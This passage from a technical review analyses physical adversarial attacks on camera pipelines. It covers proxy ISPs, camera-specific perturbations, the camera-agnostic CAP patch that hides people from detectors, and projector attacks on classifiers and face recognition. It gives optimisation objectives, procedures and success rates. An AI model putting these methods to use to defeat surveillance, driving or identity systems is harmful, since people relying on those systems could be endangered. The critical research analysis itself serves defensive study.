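According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers first trained proxy ISPs, which are differentiable copies of real ISPs, to find the best settings for the hardware. Phan and colleagues adapted this design slightly. Their proxy starts with a fixed bilinear demosaicing step, which made training more stable. It then passes the result to a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image in stages and enlarges it again to combine fine detail with wider context. The team trained the U-Net on 4,200 images to minimise the average absolute difference between its output and the real ISP's. For the lens attacks, a similar network modelled the whole path from the displayed image to the finished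 picture.

The first proxies produced pictures that looked like the real ISP's, but attacks computed through them often failed on the hardware. This can happen because the proxy is trained to match the ISP's output values, while the attack depends on how much the output changes when the input changes.

A proxy can closely match a real ISP's pixel values but have very different slopes. Suppose the ISP returns every pixel value unchanged, so its slope is 1 everywhere, and the proxy adds a ripple of at most one brightness level that repeats every four levels. Nobody would notice the difference in a picture, but the proxy's slope swings between about −0.6 and 2.6. It has the wrong sign at 28 per cent of brightness values, so PGD would move those pixels in the wrong direction.

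The training images were also ordinary photographs, so they gave the proxy no examples of how the ISP responds to the faint, structured patterns an attacker adds.

To correct this, Phan and colleagues retrained the proxy on perturbed versions of the images they planned to attack. They call the result a local proxy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take an image from the set to be attacked and pick a wrong class at random.
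2. Run PGD through the existing proxy to make a perturbation aimed at that class, with a randomly chosen strength.
3. Send the perturbed image through the real ISP and record the output.
4. Repeat this several times for every image, then continue training the proxy on the new pairs at a low learning rate.

This works even if the first proxy is poor, because its failed attacks are still roughly the right kind of pattern and the real ISP supplies the correct output for each.

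Local retraining raised the success rate by more than 12 percentage points on both hardware ISPs at every perturbation bound tested. In one example, the goal was to have a picture of a snowbird classified as a Shetland sheepdog. With the original proxy, the attack worked in simulation, but the real pipeline still classified the image as a snowbird with 48 per cent confidence. With the local proxy, the real pipeline classified it as a Shetland sheepdog with 89 per cent confidence. For up to 90 per cent of images, the classifier's confidence through the local proxy was within 0.1 of its confidence through the real chip.

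The improvement requires the attacker to have the images in advance and run altered copies of them through the target ISP. That is easy on a test bench, but a camera on a moving car never records exactly the same RAW image twice. Phan and colleagues did not test how well a local proxy works on images outside its training set.

### With and without a camera model

The direct comparison used the Cooke triplet and the Mali-C71. Each attack could change a displayed pixel by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 20 levels out of 255. This is well above the customary 8 levels because the pattern loses strength during capture. Without a camera model, the attack succeeded on 0.1 per cent of images, or one image in 1,000. In the published example, the attacks tried to get an image of a hussar monkey classified as "shoji", a Japanese paper screen. The classifier-only attack left the label at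 hussar monkey with 88 per cent confidence, while the pipeline-aware attack changed it to shoji with 99 per cent.

Because the pipeline-aware pattern was also the more visible of the two, a comparison at equal visibility would probably show a smaller gap.

The definition of success matters even more. An attack counted only if the network output one randomly chosen class, so a classifier-only attack that made it label the monkey a baboon would have counted as a failure. In the printed tests by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, any wrong label was enough, and about 28 per cent of their most fragile attacks, made without a camera model, survived photography at a bound of 16 levels.

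Phan and colleagues also tested nothing between a detailed camera model and no model at all. An attacker without access to the camera would more likely use EOT with random blur, noise and colour changes, which takes little effort. It is unknown how much EOT would have narrowed the gap between 0.1 and 95 per cent.

An experiment with a projector shows the difference between the two definitions of success. Huang and Ling (2020), in *SPAA*, projected faint patterns onto objects about 1.5 metres away and photographed them. Like Phan and colleagues, they could not differentiate through the real equipment. Measuring the gradient directly would have taken one capture for each colour value of each projector pixel, or 196,608 captures for each optimisation step. Their setup took 500 captures in three minutes, so a single step would have taken nearly 20 hours. Instead, they trained a network on those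 500 captures to predict what the camera would record, then optimised the patterns through that network.

Huang and Ling compared it with a two-step attack that first computes an ordinary digital perturbation for the photograph, then uses a second learned network to find the projection that would produce it. The table shows results over 13 scenes, with ten target labels per scene, for the smallest perturbation setting they tested.

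| Classifier | Two-step attack: chosen label | Two-step attack: any wrong label | Capture model: chosen label | Capture model: any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 20.0% | 84.6% | 41.5% | 84.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 40.8% | 100% | 73.1% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 33.9% | 100% | 69.2% | 100% |

Optimising through the capture model roughly doubled the rate at which the attack produced a chosen label but did not change the overall error rate. These figures come from only 13 trials per classifier. The difference is likely because many patterns can cause some error, so a distorted pattern often still does, while few patterns produce one particular wrong label.

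The two attacks were about equally visible. The capture model's patterns changed the photographs less by L2 distance (6.3 to 6.6, compared with 7.4 to 7.7) but slightly more by a measure of structural similarity. A looser setting raised their L2 distance to between 7.6 and 8.1, and the classifier then gave the chosen label in 68 to 92 per cent of trials.

The two-step method is only partly a classifier-only attack, because its second step uses a learned model of the equipment. Its weakness is that the first step does not account for the projector's limits. In one scene, the method placed much of its pattern in the shadow of a bucket, where the projector's light could not reach. A capture model prevents this because it predicts that the shadow will not change, whatever the projector shows.

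Huang and Ling's results also suggest that a capture model can provide useful gradients without predicting images accurately. On 200 strongly coloured projections, their model's predictions were off by an average L2 distance of 10.5, which is larger than the adversarial changes themselves, but the attacks still worked.

Phan and colleagues found that attacking through the camera also helped against a network built to resist attacks, a ResNet-152 with denoising layers trained by Xie and colleagues. Xie and colleagues had reported a success rate of 26.6 per cent for attacks applied directly to the network's input. The pipeline-aware attack, with a bound of 16 levels on the monitor, succeeded in up to 58.2 per cent of cases. The Mali-C71 had amplified the pattern, so the change that reached the network exceeded the 16 levels for which Xie and colleagues had trained it. Phan and colleagues therefore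 don't treat the result as a refutation of the defence, but it does show that a guarantee stated for the network's input doesn't necessarily hold for changes made to the scene.

Xu and colleagues tuned printed attacks to the camera by photographing the pattern at every step and treating the camera's Jacobian as the identity. They also classified the digital files of their prints. At bounds of 4, 8 and 16 levels, the network recognised none of the six images in the photographs but three of the six in the files. With ordinary PGD, it recognised none of the files but two or three of the photographs. Six images are too few for precise rates, but the results suggest that an attack tuned to one path into the network is less effective on another.

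### Fooling one camera and sparing the others

Phan and colleagues set out to make this loss complete. Let h_A be the camera under attack and h_1, h_2 and so on the cameras to be spared, all with the same network g. Ideally, the attacker would find a perturbation that gives the target class t through camera A and leaves the other cameras' predictions exactly as they were. An exact requirement of this kind is hard to satisfy, and it might leave only perturbations that barely affect camera A. The researchers therefore minimise a sum:

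L( g(h_A(x + δ)), t ) + Σ_i λ_i · L( g(h_i(x + δ)), g(h_i(x)) )

The first term is the loss of an ordinary targeted attack. Each of the other terms compares a spared camera's prediction for the altered image with its prediction for the original, and is smallest when the two are identical. The comparison covers all 1,000 class probabilities, so it penalises a drop in confidence as well as a change of label. The weights λ_i were all 1. In practice, a local proxy replaces each ISP that provides no gradients.

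The averaging and sharpening cameras from the previous section show how such a pattern can exist. Suppose that in a row of pixels in the finished picture, brightening an odd pixel by one level raises the loss by 3, and brightening an even pixel by one level lowers it by 1. An attacker who wants to raise the loss only through the averaging camera brightens the odd pixels in the scene by 5 levels and the even ones by 7.

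The averaging camera turns the alternation between 5 and 7 into 6 everywhere, which raises the loss by 18 − 6 = 12 per pair of pixels. The sharpening camera turns it into 3 and 9, and the loss changes by 9 − 9 = 0. The general brightening would raise the loss through both cameras, but the small alternation cancels this effect in the sharpening camera, the only one that passes fine detail. If the attack didn't have to leave the loss through the sharpening camera unchanged, the best attack with the same bound would brighten every pixel by 7 and raise the loss by 14 per pair, only slightly more than 12.

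Both cameras brighten the row by 6 levels on average, so their outputs share a broad shape but differ in fine detail. Similarly, in experiments by Phan and colleagues, the ISPs turned one RAW perturbation into different colour patterns that seemed to share their large-scale structure, but only one pattern fooled the network. In one case, the network classified a picture of a Japanese spaniel as a missile, with 95 per cent confidence, when the Myriad 2 processed the image. With the other three ISPs, it still classified the picture as a Japanese spaniel, with 89 to 95 per cent confidence.

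The final version of the paper splits each PGD update into two steps, one that helps to fool camera A and one that restores the other cameras' predictions. This might help because it prevents the larger gradients from determining the update's direction alone. For example, suppose that at one pixel the gradient of camera A's term is −0.03 and those of the other cameras' terms add up to +0.05. A joint update uses the sum, +0.02, and darkens the pixel, just as it would without camera A's term. Separate updates move the pixel up one step and down one step, leaving it unchanged. Where the gradients agree in sign, separate updates move the pixel two steps in the same direction.

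Phan and colleagues write that alternating gave better results, but the size of the improvement is unclear. Their preprint describes the joint update, and its tables of ISP results have the same numbers as those in the final version.

### The transfer tables

The next table shows the results for the ISPs. In each cell, the first figure is for an ordinary pipeline-aware attack, which does not account for other cameras, and the second is for a camera-specific attack. The paper calls these "untargeted" and "targeted" camera attacks, although both aim at a chosen class.

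| Attack made for | Result on Myriad 2 | Result on Mali-C71 | Result on bilateral-filter ISP | Result on demosaicing-only ISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | 93.5% / 92.2% | 28.4% / 4.3% | 31.3% / 0.0% | 39.7% / 0.0% |
| Mali-C71 | 34.3% / 4.8% | 94.4% / 93.8% | 14.5% / 0.0% | 18.7% / 0.0% |
| Bilateral-filter ISP | 29.8% / 4.7% | 18.9% / 4.5% | 97.3% / 97.3% | 94.3% / 0.0% |
| Demosaicing-only ISP | 25.2% / 4.8% | 23.3% / 4.2% | 40.4% / 0.0% | 98.2% / 98.2% |

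When the attacked and tested ISPs are the same, the figure is the share of images that received the target label. Otherwise it is the transfer rate, which counts any wrong label. An ordinary attack on the Mali-C71 therefore caused a wrong label through the Myriad 2 in 34.3 per cent of cases, but probably produced the intended label less often.

Even ordinary pipeline-aware attacks were fairly specific to the ISP they were made for. Their transfer rate averaged 33 per cent over the twelve pairs of different ISPs, although the network and the RAW file were the same. The highest rate and the largest difference between directions were for the two software ISPs, which differ only in the bilateral filter. Of the attacks made for the ISP with the filter, 94.3 per cent worked on the one without it, but only 40.4 per cent transferred in the opposite direction. A pattern that survives denoising also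 works without it, but a pattern made without denoising may consist largely of what the filter removes.

Attacks on one hardware chip did not always transfer better to the other chip than to the software ISPs. Attacks on the Mali-C71 did transfer better to the Myriad 2, as Phan and colleagues point out, but attacks on the Myriad 2 transferred better to both software ISPs than to the Mali-C71.

Camera-specific optimisation reduced the average transfer rate from 33 to 2.3 per cent, while the success rate against the attacked ISP fell by at most 1.3 points. All of the remaining transfer was to the hardware chips, at 4.2 to 4.8 per cent. Errors in the hardware proxies probably explain it, since the software ISPs can supply exact gradients.

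Camera-specific attacks also had little effect on the classifier's confidence for images processed by the spared pipelines. Confidence shifted by more than 0.15 for at most 7.1 per cent of images, compared with 30 to 97 per cent under ordinary attacks, depending on the pair of ISPs.

Phan and colleagues also report a stricter success rate in their supplement. An attack succeeds only if the attacked camera gives the target label and every spared camera keeps its original label, with confidence changing by no more than 0.15. By this measure, 87.6 per cent of attacks on the Myriad 2 succeeded, 88.9 per cent on the Mali-C71, 91.4 per cent on the bilateral-filter ISP and 92.1 per cent on the demosaicing-only one.

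The lens results were similar but somewhat weaker. Ordinary attacks reached the target label in 96.7 per cent of cases with the Fujinon lens and 95.9 per cent with the Cooke triplet. Of the Fujinon attacks, 41.4 per cent transferred to the Cooke triplet, and 34.3 per cent transferred the other way. Camera-specific attacks lowered these transfer rates to 4.5 and 5.2 per cent, but success rates on the attacked lens also fell, to 90.7 and 91.5 per cent, a larger drop than for the ISPs. The paper's conclusion gives "more than 90%" for both ISP and lens attacks. This is true of the plain success rates, but the strict rates for lenses were 82.6 per cent for the Fujinon and 83.9 per cent for the Cooke triplet.

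### The limits of the experiment

The ISP attacks never passed through a lens, so an attacker would have to alter the data inside the camera, between the sensor and the ISP. That requires far more access than putting up a poster. The paper calls them physical attacks because real hardware captured and processed the images. *Adversarial RAW* assumes the same kind of access and argues that tampering at this stage is harder to spot because nobody looks at RAW data directly. Only the lens experiments show that a camera-specific pattern can work from outside the camera, though the scene in those experiments was a glowing screen.

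The bound on the RAW changes was 2,000 on a 16-bit scale, or about 3 per cent of the full range. It is not directly comparable to the usual bound of 8 levels out of 255, because RAW values have not yet passed through a tone curve. With the common gamma curve, an increase of that size becomes about 16 levels at 5 per cent of full brightness and about 4 levels at 80 per cent. The preprint describes the perturbation as imperceptible, but the final paper says only that the researchers chose the bound so that the attack would succeed reliably.

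Phan and colleagues knew the network's weights and used the same network with all four pipelines. They did not test whether a camera-specific pattern would still work on the targeted camera, or still spare the others, with a different network.

Each hardware camera that the attack was meant to spare also needed its own local proxy, and so its own set of captures. The optimisation spares only the cameras that the attacker includes in it. For any other camera, the best available guide to whether the attack will affect it is the transfer rate of ordinary attacks, which ranged from 14.5 to 94.3 per cent. An attacker who wants to affect only one model of camera would therefore need access to all the others.

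The camera-specific test used only two lenses, one sensor and one monitor, and no independent group appears to have repeated it on other hardware. Several have adopted the broader idea of optimising through a model of the capture process, including in *CAPAA* and *VIPA*, two projector attacks from the line of work that began with *SPAA*. *CAPAA* (2025) gives the usual reason, that optimising through the real equipment is highly inefficient even with methods that don't need gradients.

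The task was to classify still images, whereas self-driving and surveillance systems mostly need to find objects in video, and a detector makes many overlapping predictions per frame. Biton and colleagues offer some evidence on detectors. They optimised projected patches through a real camera, and on a potted plant these patches lowered the confidence of three detectors to between 0.41 and 0.56. Digitally computed and printed patches left it between 0.70 and 0.96. As with their other results, part of the difference may come from the projector's stronger signal.

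Other groups have applied camera modelling to attacks on face recognition. *ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) combines a simulated ISP with a model of how skin reflects projected light, so that the attack works under varied imaging conditions. *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts its attack to the particular projector and camera in use.

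Phan and colleagues also kept the camera fixed, pointing straight at the centre of the monitor. A proxy trained this way learns that single viewpoint along with the lens and ISP. In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) tested the effect of moving the camera. They optimised projected patterns for five scenes and photographed each scene from 20 new positions, some more than 50 degrees to the side. Patterns from the original *SPAA* method caused an error in 58 per cent of cases and produced the chosen label in only 7 per cent. For *CAPAA*, which also models a single viewpoint but optimises against several classifiers at once, the figures were 57 and 19 per cent.

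Han and colleagues replaced the single-view model with a three-dimensional one. They photographed each scene from 18 positions and used Gaussian splatting to reconstruct it as a cloud of small, soft-edged discs. The model predicts how projected light would look from any angle. The attack averages its loss over all 18 positions, much as EOT averages over random transformations. This change raised the error rate to 75 per cent and the rate at which the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to 32 per cent.

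In a further test on three new scenes, Han and colleagues isolated the effect of averaging over positions. They used the same three-dimensional model throughout, but optimised some patterns for one position and others for five. Patterns optimised for one position reached the chosen label in 10 per cent of cases, and those optimised for five did so in 21 per cent. An attack optimised for only one position is therefore fragile, even with a good model of the capture process.

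A few centimetres between camera lenses may be enough to weaken an attack. When Biton and colleagues used the higher of the detection scores from their stereo camera's two lenses, confidence in the attacked model car was 0.59, compared with 0.16 through a single lens. For the stop sign, it was 0.13 instead of 0.

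## Can one pattern fool many different cameras?

*Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a printed patch called the Camera-Agnostic Patch (CAP). It hid a person from a detector in at least 90 per cent of the photographs from each of six cameras, although its designers had modelled none of them. Phan and colleagues, by contrast, wanted to fool one camera without fooling others. CAP's physical results are strong, but the paper's control experiments leave it unclear how much of the success comes from simulating a camera.

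### A game over the camera's settings

Wei and colleagues first photographed the same scenes with several cameras. The detector's confidence varied considerably between cameras for people carrying a patch, but hardly at all for people without one. In one scene, the detector missed a person carrying AdvPatch (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) in the photo from a Samsung phone but detected them in the photos from the other five cameras.

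CAP therefore trains its patch against a simulated camera whose settings are repeatedly adjusted to make the patch fail. The simulated camera is a proxy ISP, a U-Net that takes an image and six settings and returns the image as an ISP with those settings would render it. The U-Net was trained on 2,270 pairs of images from an open-source software ISP, and no data from a real camera. Four of the settings control colour and tone: brightness and contrast, hue and saturation, gamma, and the colour correction matrix. The other two control noise reduction, one through a spatial filter and one through non-local means, which averages similar-looking parts of an image.

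Let P be the patch, Θ the six settings, f the proxy ISP, I a photograph of people, g the detector and Y the true positions of the people. The loss L measures how far the detector's output is from Y. The two objectives are

P* = argmax_P L( g( I, f(P; Θ) ), Y )

Θ* = argmin_Θ L( g( I, f(P; Θ) ), Y )

The attacker changes the patch to increase the detector's errors, and an opposing optimiser changes the camera settings to reduce them. They alternate: the attacker updates the patch for 20 steps while the settings stay fixed, then the optimiser adjusts the settings for 20 steps while the patch stays fixed. Generative adversarial networks use the same scheme to train an image generator against a network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones.

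The proxy processes only the patch, which is then pasted into a finished photograph, so it cannot reproduce effects that depend on the surroundings, such as automatic white balance or local tone mapping. Wei and colleagues also left out exposure time, aperture and ISO.

### Worst case and average

EOT could use the same proxy. It would draw the six settings at random and maximise the average loss, E_Θ[L], whereas CAP's objective is to maximise the smallest loss, min_Θ L. The two methods can lead to different patches. Suppose patch A produces losses of 9, 9 and 0 on three cameras, and patch B produces 5 on each. Patch A has the higher average, 6 against 5, so it scores better under EOT even though it fails completely on the third camera. Patch B scores better under CAP's objective because its smallest loss is 5, against 0 for patch A.

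Random sampling can also miss rare weaknesses. If a patch fails only when all six settings are in the top fifth of their ranges, only one random draw in 15,625 will reveal the failure on average. A gradient-based optimiser may find it in a few steps.

A worst-case objective has two drawbacks. The patch has to withstand the whole range of settings, and a wide range may include settings that produce pictures no manufacturer would accept. The optimiser also works on only one setting at a time, so the patch may adapt to the current one and lose its effect under earlier ones.

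Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, proposed a compromise between the two objectives. For K conditions, such as K image transformations, let F_i be the attacker's loss under condition i, where a lower value now means a more successful attack. The method solves

min_δ max_w [ Σ_i w_i · F_i(δ) − (c/2) · ‖w − 1/K‖² ]

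The weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. If c is zero, all the weight goes to the condition under which the attack does worst. As c grows, the weights approach equality and the method approaches EOT. A moderate c gives more weight to difficult conditions but still gives some to the others.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, with four classifiers. Each attacked image came in six versions: unaltered, flipped horizontally, flipped vertically, brightened, gamma-corrected and cropped. The attack counted as a success only if it fooled the classifier on all six. The success rate averaged 61.4 per cent with equal weights and 67.1 per cent with adjusted ones.

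Most of that gain came from horizontal flips and crops. Changes in brightness and gamma had barely hindered the equal-weight attack, and the adjusted weights made the attack slightly weaker under them. Moderate tone changes were therefore not the worst case in that experiment. CAP's changes are more extreme. Its gamma setting appears to range from 0.4 to 2.0, because *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives that range for a proxy built from the same simulator with the same six settings. Used as exponents, these values turn a brightness of 0.25 into 0.57 or 0.06.

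Choosing the worst transformation was not new either. *Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes setting each transformation to the strength that most hinders the attack, instead of a random strength, to help attacks transfer between networks.

### Five ISP settings in simulation

The digital test used 288 photographs with 855 people from INRIAPerson, a standard pedestrian dataset. The detector was YOLOv5, whose weights the attacker knew. Each patch was one-fifth as tall as the person it covered. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of previously detected people whom the detector no longer finds. A stronger attack also lowers the average precision (AP). The table gives both measures for five of the nine patches, with the original images and four altered ISP settings.

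| Patch | Original: ASR / AP | ISP 1 | ISP 2 | ISP 3 | ISP 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.3 / 81.7 | 14.9 / 79.3 | 11.0 / 80.2 | 10.9 / 79.8 | 8.5 / 80.1 |
| AdvPatch | 19.7 / 67.7 | 38.3 / 60.4 | 30.4 / 65.8 | 28.2 / 64.5 | 22.9 / 68.6 |
| AdvT-shirt | 14.6 / 76.6 | 21.9 / 73.0 | 18.8 / 76.1 | 21.2 / 71.7 | 14.1 / 76.5 |
| T-SEA | 44.5 / 21.2 | 53.0 / 27.0 | 52.7 / 22.8 | 44.7 / 26.3 | 47.4 / 24.7 |
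| CAP | 54.4 / 37.7 | 64.5 / 24.3 | 73.8 / 25.7 | 57.4 / 37.8 | 68.2 / 31.8 |

CAP has the highest success rate in every column, but T-SEA, a patch from 2023, looks stronger by AP in all but one. The rankings differ because T-SEA makes the detector draw many extra boxes.

AP falls when a detector misses people and also when false boxes rank above correct ones. In a picture of ten people, a patch that hides five and causes no false boxes gives an AP of 50 per cent and a success rate of 50 per cent. A patch that hides nobody but adds ten false boxes with higher confidence than the correct ones also gives an AP of 50 per cent, but its success rate is zero. The second patch would be of little use to someone trying to avoid detection, though false boxes could still disrupt a system that counts people or brakes for them.

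### Do ISPs naturally weaken patches?

Wei and colleagues tested nine patches under four altered ISP settings, and the attacks succeeded more often than on the original images in 35 of the 36 comparisons. The exception was AdvT-shirt under ISP 4, where the success rate fell by half a point. These results are evidence against their claim that ISP processing inherently weakens attacks, which is their reason for treating the ISP as the opponent in their game.

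Part of the increase is unrelated to adversarial patterns, since the success rate of random noise, which does not exploit any particular network, also doubled under ISP 1. The altered settings probably make some people harder to detect whatever they carry. Subtracting the noise patch's rate roughly corrects for this, and after that correction neither AdvPatch nor T-SEA appears to weaken generally under the altered settings. AdvPatch's advantage over noise was 12.4 points on the original images and between 14.4 and 23.4 points under the altered settings. T-SEA's advantage stayed within about five points of its original value, rising under three settings and falling under one.

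The AP results give the claim some support only for T-SEA, where the detector's AP recovered under all four settings. For most other patches, AP fell.

To support the claim, Wei and colleagues cite *All You Need is RAW*, in which Zhang and colleagues used learned ISPs to defend against faint digital perturbations. This result does not imply that an ISP also weakens patches, because denoising largely preserves a patch's strong edges.

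### Six real cameras

For the physical test, one participant carried a printed patch and another carried none. Wei and colleagues took 20 pictures of them per patch with each of six devices, a Sony camera, a Canon camera and four phones. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which the detector missed the person with the patch. The two rows just above the full method are versions of CAP with parts removed.

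| Patch | Sony α7R4 | Canon DS126231 | iPhone 15 | Redmi K20 | Huawei P50 | Samsung S22 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AdvPatch | 20 | 35 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 17.5 |
| T-SEA | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| CAP without an ISP model | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 | 70.0 |
| CAP with random ISP settings | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 68.3 |
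| Full CAP | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 95.8 |

Full CAP worked on every camera tested, even though it was trained entirely digitally. Biton and colleagues later concluded that patches have to be learned through a real camera, but CAP is a counterexample, at least for hiding people from a known detector.

T-SEA's collapse is partly due to the scoring rule, which counted a box around only half of the body as a detection. Such partial boxes are typical of T-SEA.

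The physical and digital rates are not directly comparable. According to the project page, the digital test used a confidence threshold of 0.001, while the physical test used 0.25. A person detected with a confidence of 0.2 would count as found in the digital test but hidden in the physical one. That difference alone could explain why CAP appears to work better in the real world than in simulation.

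### What the ablation isolates

The two reduced versions of CAP form an ablation, a test that removes one component at a time. One version has no ISP model, and its physical success rate was 70.0 per cent. The other keeps the ISP proxy but picks its six settings at random during training, which amounts to EOT over ISP settings, and it reached 68.3 per cent. Modelling the ISP therefore did not improve physical success by itself. The rate rose to 95.8 per cent only when the game was included.

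In the full counts, the random version did worse than the one without an ISP on the Redmi and Samsung phones, and both versions varied by 30 points between their best and worst cameras. These counts do not support Wei and colleagues' description of the random version as better and steadier, which they based on example photographs in which it succeeded on those two phones. With only 20 pictures per camera, chance could produce a 30-point spread even if the cameras made no difference.

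CAP also had most of its advantage over AdvPatch without any camera modelling, as the version without an ISP succeeded four times as often as AdvPatch. *DOEPatch* (2023), a paper on patches trained against several detectors, notes that AdvPatch was designed for YOLOv2. If Wei and colleagues used the published pattern without retraining it for YOLOv5, AdvPatch's poor results are partly due to the change of network rather than the change of camera.

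In digital tests on the original images, the detector's AP was 52.8 with the no-ISP patch, 45.5 with the random version and 37.7 with the full one, so random settings did help here, and the game helped further. But the patches in this test didn't pass through a simulated ISP, so the improvement can't have come from working better under new camera settings. Varying a patch's colours and smoothness during training may keep it from depending on fragile detail, as other kinds of data augmentation do.

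The game may have helped for the same reason. Training a patch against an opponent that controls rotation or distance instead of the ISP could test this. If that patch also reached about 95 per cent on the six cameras, the improvement would come from the game rather than the camera model. The paper's defence tests also complicate the comparison, because JPEG compression raised the two reduced patches to about 90 per cent and lowered the full one only to 93.3, leaving them about three points apart.

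CAP therefore shows that one patch can work on several unfamiliar cameras, and that worst-case training produced a better patch than random training. It does not show that the six simulated settings represent the differences between real cameras. Its results are compatible with the poor transfer between ISPs that Phan and colleagues found, because their experiments allowed only small changes to the RAW values, whereas a patch can use the full range of printable colours. Even a CAP patch made without any camera model succeeded in 70 per cent of photographs.

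### The same camera model with projected light

The projector attack *ProjAttacker* applies a very similar camera model to face recognition. Its pattern has the features of another person's face, and the attacker aligns it with their own eyebrows, eye and nose. To predict the colours on the skin, Liu and colleagues combine the projector's spectrum with that of sunlight, multiply by the share of each wavelength that skin reflects, and convert the result to a colour. They then pass the picture through a proxy ISP with CAP's six settings.

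This models how the attacker's light mixes with the light already in the scene, a step that CAP leaves out. But the conversion uses standard functions for human colour vision, and a camera's filters respond to wavelengths differently. The skin data also come from a single reflectance curve for Asian skin, so the predicted colours may be less accurate for other people.

Random shifts and rotations during training make the pattern less sensitive to misalignment. Liu and colleagues report that alignment caused negligible problems in 50 physical tests. Those tests do not show whether the six ISP settings cover the differences between cameras.

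*ProjAttacker* is not independent evidence for CAP's camera model. The two attacks' proxies come from the same simulator and have 2,270 training pairs, and Wei and Liu worked on both attacks. A user study with 30 participants compared how inconspicuous, practical and attractive *ProjAttacker* and two other face attacks were, which does not test the camera model.

### New cameras and new networks

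For a small perturbation δ, the change in loss is approximately q · (Jδ), as described earlier. Changing the camera changes its Jacobian J, while changing the network changes the gradient q, so transfer between cameras is distinct from transfer between networks. Coarse, strongly coloured patterns look much the same through most cameras, but two networks may still respond to them differently.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of transfer in *SwitchPatch*, using a stop-sign patch that stays inactive under ordinary light. Under coloured light, the patch makes a detector either miss the sign or read it as a different one, depending on the light. They trained the patch with EOT, using shifts in colour and intensity but no ISP model, and assumed that the attacker did not know the camera's brand, resolution or lens.

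| What changed | Hiding the sign | Changing its label |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: RealSense D435i, iPhone 11 Pro Max or DJI Action 3, all with YOLOv5 | 90.6–96.7% | 56.1–60.9% |
| Network: patches made for YOLOv3, YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN, tested on the other two | 81.2–94.7% | 56.4–88.7% |

Results varied less between cameras than between networks, especially when the aim was to change the label. Only three cameras were tested, but simple EOT was evidently enough for the patch to work on all of them. Sunlight mattered far more than the choice of camera or network. The patch hid the sign in 96.7 per cent of cases at twilight, but only 20.3 per cent at around two in the afternoon, when daylight overpowered the coloured light.

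Most patches advertised as transferable in 2026 are designed to fool networks they weren't trained on. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a single AdvAD patch on two detectors and tested it on a third. The next table shows mean average precision (mAP), or AP averaged over object classes, on MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. An asterisk marks a network not used in training. With a plain grey patch, mAP was 58.9 for YOLOv5, 47.0 for Faster R-CNN and 56.9 for SSD.

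| Networks used in training | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.1 | 33.9* | 21.0 |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.2* | 28.3 | 29.0 |
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN (AdvAD) | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1* |
| All three | 22.9 | 29.4 | 30.7 |

The patches transfer, since mAP on each network not used in training is well below its value with the grey patch. The choice of training networks has an uneven effect, though, as YOLOv5's mAP fell further with a patch trained without it than with one trained on YOLOv5 and SSD together. Like T-SEA's scores, these don't separate missed objects from false boxes, and Zhu and colleagues observed false boxes in their simulated driving scenes.

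During training, AdvAD shifts weight toward the networks that its patch already fools, which is the opposite of what a worst-case game would do. Its update subtracts an amount proportional to each network's loss from that network's weight, and a high loss means that the patch is not fooling the network. If two networks start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.8 and 0.2, a step size of 0.1 changes their weights to 0.42 and 0.48 before rescaling. In practice the adjustment hardly mattered, because removing it changed mAP by less than half a point on all three networks.

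By contrast, the method of Wang and colleagues gives more weight to the network that is hardest to fool. On images of handwritten digits, it raised the share of images that fooled four known classifiers at once from 48.2 to 90.2 per cent, with each pixel changed by at most 0.2. Zhu and colleagues describe *DOEPatch* as a similar min-max approach for detectors. It does for networks roughly what CAP does for ISP settings, but a pattern that fools every network used in training may still fail against a new one.

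Studies disagree on how well patches transfer between different kinds of detector. *AdvSerial* (2026), on attacks against roadside pedestrian detectors, found that a patch made for YOLOv5 fooled YOLOv2 87 per cent of the time, but patches made for YOLO models fooled Faster R-CNN only 4 to 30 per cent of the time. Patches made for D-DETR, a transformer-based detector, fooled YOLO models about 74 per cent of the time, while patches made for YOLO models fooled D-DETR 16 to 62 per cent of the time. However, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN in both directions.

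Training a pattern against several networks may narrow such gaps. The vehicle camouflage in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) succeeded in 66 to 73 per cent of physical tests against three families of networks. It succeeded more often in simulation, and the paper attributes the drop mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

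Projector attacks have also begun to target more than one kind of variation at once. *VIPA* optimizes its patterns with a single objective over every pairing of classifier and camera position in its training set, so the patterns have to work when the network and the view change together. The objective includes no variation in how the camera's ISP processes the image.

An outsider attacking a real system usually wouldn't know its camera or its network. Neither CAP nor *SwitchPatch* reports results for every combination of several cameras and networks, and AdvAD's physical tests consist of example pictures. CAP's attacker had full access to YOLOv5, and the presentation slides leave simulated lenses, surveillance cameras and detectors that the attacker cannot inspect to future work.

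## Which attacks work only because of the camera's optics, timing or electronics?

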